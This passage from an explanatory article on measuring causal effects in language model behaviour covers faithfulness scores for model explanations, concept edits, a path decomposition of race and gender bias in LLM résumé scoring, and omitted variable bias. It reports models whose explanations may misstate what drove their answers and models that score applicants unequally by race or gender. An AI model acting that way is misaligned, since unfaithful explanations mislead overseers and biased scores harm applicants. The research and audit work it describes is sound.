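The faithfulness score can be misleading when reported without the effects, because it is a correlation and doesn't depend on their absolute size. In a question about which of two office workers is productive, no concept had an effect above 0.03 on Claude's answers. Claude's faithfulness score was still 0.82, because the concept it always cited happened to have the largest of these effects.

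### Concepts that cannot change alone

The method assumes that an editor can change each concept without changing the others. In the anorexia question, deleting the statement that the patient was anorexic had an effect of at most 0.04 on any of the three models. The diagnosis surely mattered, but the models could still infer it from her refusal to eat and her insistence that she was fat. Matton and colleagues suggest changing related concepts together in future work, which would measure their combined influence rather than the direct effect of any one of them. This problem is smaller when a value is replaced rather than removed, because the model can read the new value instead of guessing.

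Some concepts overlap by definition. For example, a patient's symptoms may also be the reason for the visit, so an edit can't change one without changing the other. The researchers found overlapping concepts in two of the 15 questions they checked from each dataset. They also found errors in 6% of the rewrites they checked for the social bias task and 10% for the medical one. The study has no paraphrase baseline, so some of each effect may come from rewording.

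*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how to train models toward a similar standard. The researchers insert a factor into a prompt and reward the model for mentioning that factor in its explanation if the insertion changed the decision, and for omitting it if not. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so this also tests a direct effect. Like a flip rate, however, this yes-or-no measure misses shifts in probability that don't change the answer.

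### Splitting a disparity into paths

Unlike an explanation of a single answer, a discrimination audit concerns differences between groups, which can arise through qualifications as well as prejudice. Yu and colleagues therefore report the total effect of race or gender on résumé scores and also split it by causal path. Each model reads a job description and one of the study's population-based résumés, then gives a score from 0 to 100. For race, A = 0 means non-White and A = 1 means White, so a positive effect favours White applicants.

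They divide the mediators into two groups. Education and years of experience are job-related, and the path through them represents what US law calls business necessity. Name and home state are proxies for group membership, and the path through them represents redlining, the use of such proxies to disadvantage a group. Let Y(1, b, r) be the score of a White applicant, where b and r are 1 if the qualifications and the proxies have the values they would have for a White applicant, and 0 if they have the values they would have for a non-White one. Leaving aside any influence of the two groups of mediators on each other, the definitions are:

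Job-related effect = ½ × [(Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 0, 1)) + (Y(1, 1, 0) − Y(1, 0, 0))]

Proxy effect = ½ × [(Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 1, 0)) + (Y(1, 0, 1) − Y(1, 0, 0))]

Each formula changes one group of mediators twice, once with the other group at its old values and once with it at its new values, and averages the two changes in Y. The two effects add up to Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(1, 0, 0), the total indirect effect.

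Suppose, using invented scores, that Y(1, 0, 0) is 60, new qualifications alone raise it to 66, new proxies alone lower it to 58, and both together give 62. The job-related effect is ½ × (4 + 6) = 5 and the proxy effect is ½ × (−4 − 2) = −3. The interaction is 62 − 66 − 58 + 60 = −2, and averaging splits it equally between the two paths.

### When the paths have opposite signs

The table shows four of the published results. The gender rows give the effect of being a man rather than a woman.

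| Model and occupation | Attribute | Total | Direct | Proxies | Job-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, software developers | Race | −0.412 | +0.552 | −0.261 | −0.703 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, nurses | Race | +0.081 | −0.387 | +0.352 | +0.116 |
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | Gender | −0.034 | −0.881 | −0.778 | +1.625 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, with photo | Gender | +7.164 | +7.364 | −0.389 | +0.189 |

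For software developers, Llama-3.1-8B gave White applicants 0.412 points less in total than non-White applicants. The direct effect favoured White applicants by 0.552 points, but the indirect effect was −0.261 − 0.703 = −0.964 points. An auditor who saw only the total effect would conclude that the model slightly favours non-White applicants, the opposite of what the direct effect alone would suggest. The 95% confidence intervals for the total, direct and indirect effects all exclude zero, but the interval for the proxy path includes it.

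In the second and third rows, opposing paths cancel almost completely, and the total effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This happened in six of the study's 120 tests. Effects also partly cancel within GPT-4o-mini's indirect effect, where men gain 1.625 points through qualifications but lose about half as much through proxies.

The direct effects for text résumés are hard to interpret. These résumés don't state the applicant's race or gender, and the rules that generate them use the name, state, education, experience, age and occupation. Once these are fixed, race can't affect the text, so its true direct effect on the score should be zero. Yu and colleagues nevertheless found a significant direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests without photos. They suggest that the models infer the attribute from clues such as names or education, but by their own definitions, an influence that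 passes through a name or a degree is indirect.

Their estimation method may explain the discrepancy. They estimate the required averages from the scores of ordinary résumés instead of writing résumés with mixed attributes. To keep the estimates stable, they sort degrees into three levels, states into four regions, and surnames by the racial group of most people who have them. Associate's and bachelor's degrees, for example, share a level. If White applicants have one of the two more often, any resulting difference in score can appear as a direct effect of race. The estimates also depend on rare combinations, such as men with typically female first names. The +0.552 is therefore weak evidence that Llama-3.1-8B favours White developers directly. A stronger test would give the model the same qualifications under different names, although by these definitions that test would measure the proxy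 path.

Photos create a direct path that the mediators do not cover. For construction labourers, adding a synthetic photo to an image of the résumé raised InternVL2-8B's direct effect in favour of men from 0.14 to 7.36 points. The direct effect grew noticeably in eight of the 20 such comparisons. Yu and colleagues caution that the photos may also differ in hairstyle, glasses and other uncontrolled details.

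### Which paths are unfair?

There is a strong case that a direct effect of race is unfair, because applications that differ only in race should receive the same score. An opposite effect through qualifications doesn't remove this unfairness to individuals. Suppose a model adds one point for White applicants and two points for a master's degree, which non-White applicants in this occupation hold more often. The group averages might match, but a non-White applicant without the degree would still score one point lower than an equally qualified White applicant.

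Names have no bearing on how well someone does a job, so an effect through names is also hard to defend. An effect through home state is more debatable, because an employer might reasonably prefer a nurse who already lives and is licensed in the hospital's state. Yu and colleagues accept that the mediators could be sorted differently and that the right way to sort them depends on the country and the job.

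The path through education and experience is the most contested. An employer who ignored experience would hire worse staff, and the law allows for this through the business necessity defence. But differences in qualifications may result from discrimination at school or in earlier jobs, and a model that rewards those qualifications passes the disadvantage on. A model can also give a relevant criterion too much weight, for instance by giving construction labourers extra points for a master's degree. The job-related effect measures how much of the disparity passes through qualifications, but it doesn't determine how much should pass through them.

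Splitting the interaction evenly also affects the verdict. In the invented example, better qualifications were worth six points with the old name and four with the new one. Giving less credit for the same qualifications because of a name looks like discrimination, but the formula counts half of that shortfall as job-related.

The total effect still belongs in an audit because it describes what happens to each group overall. A US disparate-impact case usually begins with a comparison of outcomes, such as selection rates, and then turns to the reasons. Yu and colleagues state that their estimates cannot settle whether a path is fair, because that is a normative question. Reporting the total effect together with the effect along each path lets readers who disagree about whether, say, the path through education is fair draw their own conclusions from the same numbers.

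### Attributes that occur together

Some attributes of a text usually appear together although neither causes the other. Optimistic writing, for example, also tends to express positive emotion. *Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) defines the natural effect of optimism as the average response to optimistic texts minus the average response to other texts, where each group keeps the other attributes that usually accompany it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) defines the isolated effect as the difference in average response between texts with and without the attribute when the rest of the text follows the same distribution in both groups. Both studies concern human readers and real-world outcomes, but the definitions also work when the reader is a language model.

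Suppose readers rate texts as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | No positive emotion | Positive emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimistic | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Optimistic | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Half of the texts are optimistic. Positive emotion appears in 90% of the optimistic texts and 30% of the others, and so in 60% overall. The two effects are

Natural effect = (0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 3.2) − (0.3 × 4.0 + 0.7 × 3.0) = 0.98

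Isolated effect = 0.6 × (4.4 − 4.0) + 0.4 × (3.2 − 3.0) = 0.32

The isolated effect depends on the distribution the researcher chooses for the rest of the text. It is 0.38 if positive emotion is as common as in optimistic texts and 0.26 if it is as common as in non-optimistic texts. The second calculation has the same form as Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect.

The natural effect equals the total effect only if optimism itself causes the differences that accompany it and nothing else links them to it. If a writer's good mood produced both the optimism and the positive emotion, making the text more optimistic would not by itself add positive emotion, so the edit would raise the rating by far less than 0.98.

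In 2023, Lin and colleagues preferred natural effects because optimism so rarely occurs without positive emotion that its isolated effect is hard to interpret. In 2025, they argued for isolated effects, using the example of machine-written texts that contain both factual errors and inflammatory language. A developer deciding whether to fix the errors, the tone or both needs to know the separate effect of each.

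Natural effects can also change from one community to another. Lin and colleagues studied which features make readers judge a comment as hate speech. They used comments from Reddit, then gave more weight to those that resembled comments on Gab, another social media site. Internet slang, words expressing insight and mentions of family had no significant effect on Reddit, but after the reweighting all three made a comment seem less hateful. A researcher who reports a natural effect should therefore name the population of texts it describes.

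### Omitted variable bias

To estimate an isolated effect from existing texts, a researcher has to describe the rest of each text and adjust for it. Every description is incomplete, and if it leaves out something that accompanies the attribute and also influences readers, the estimate includes the effect of what was left out. This error is called omitted variable bias. In the example, a researcher who didn't record positive emotion would report 0.98 instead of 0.32.

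Lin and colleagues combine a model that predicts readers' responses with weights that make texts with and without the attribute comparable. The estimate is unbiased if either part is correct. To check how much an omission could matter, they use the bound

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting the response. A low value means that the description captures what readers react to, which is called fidelity. ν² is the average squared weight, and it measures overlap, the degree to which similar texts occur both with and without the attribute. If a text of a certain kind has only a 1% chance of containing the attribute, each one that does contain it gets a weight of 100. The researcher chooses C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted features could explain about the response and the weights, respectively.

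A more detailed description of the rest of a text usually improves fidelity but worsens overlap, because it makes the attribute easier to predict. Lin and colleagues summarise this trade-off in a robustness value, |estimate| / (σ × ν). Omitted features could reverse the sign of the estimate only if the product C_Y × C_D exceeded this value.

They tested the method on Amazon reviews with artificial "helpfulness" scores calculated from ten categories of words, so the true effects were known. As they adjusted for more categories, the estimates came closer to the truth and the robustness values rose. A harder test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs and compared the estimates with a clinical trial's result. Most estimates had the right sign, but every confidence interval for the isolated effect included both zero and the trial's result. The estimate closest to the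 trial's had one of the two highest robustness values. Its lower bound stayed above zero even for an omission as large as hiding drug names, body weights and words such as "loss". That bound allows for omitted features but not sampling error, so it doesn't make up for the wide confidence interval.

A high robustness value also doesn't mean that the size of an estimate is right, because it only measures how secure the sign is. If the invented ratings have a standard deviation of 1 within each cell of the table, the robustness value is about 0.12 for the correct estimate of 0.32 and about 0.45 for the biased estimate of 0.98. Both estimates have the correct sign, and the biased one has the higher value mainly because the bias makes the estimate larger.

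Generating new texts does not automatically remove the problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) vary a chosen feature by steering a language model's internal representations as it generates text. They find that simple estimates are still significantly biased, because the text carries both the feature and everything that has to be adjusted for. They reduce the error by residualising the covariates, which means removing from them whatever another variable predicts.

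### From question to effect to text

The table lists common questions, the effect to report for each, and the texts a researcher needs. When paths may have opposite signs, researchers should report the total and direct effects together, using a measure that keeps the sign.

| Question | Effect to report | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts in this text influenced the answer? | Natural direct effect of each fact | The original, and a version with only that fact changed |
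| Does the model treat equally qualified applicants differently? | Natural direct effect, or controlled direct effect at one set of qualifications | The same qualifications under different names |
| How would the score differ if the applicant had belonged to another group? | Total effect | The original, and a version in which the consequences of group membership change too |
| How much of that difference depends on qualifications changing? | Total indirect effect | The new name with the old qualifications, and the new name with the new ones |
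| What difference would remain if the model treated everyone as it treats the original group? | Pure indirect effect | The old name with the old qualifications, and the old name with the new ones |
| How do readers respond to texts of this kind as people write them? | Natural effect of the attribute | Representative texts with and without the attribute |
| What would a writer achieve by changing this attribute alone? | Isolated effect of the attribute | Texts with and without the attribute, with the same mix of other features |
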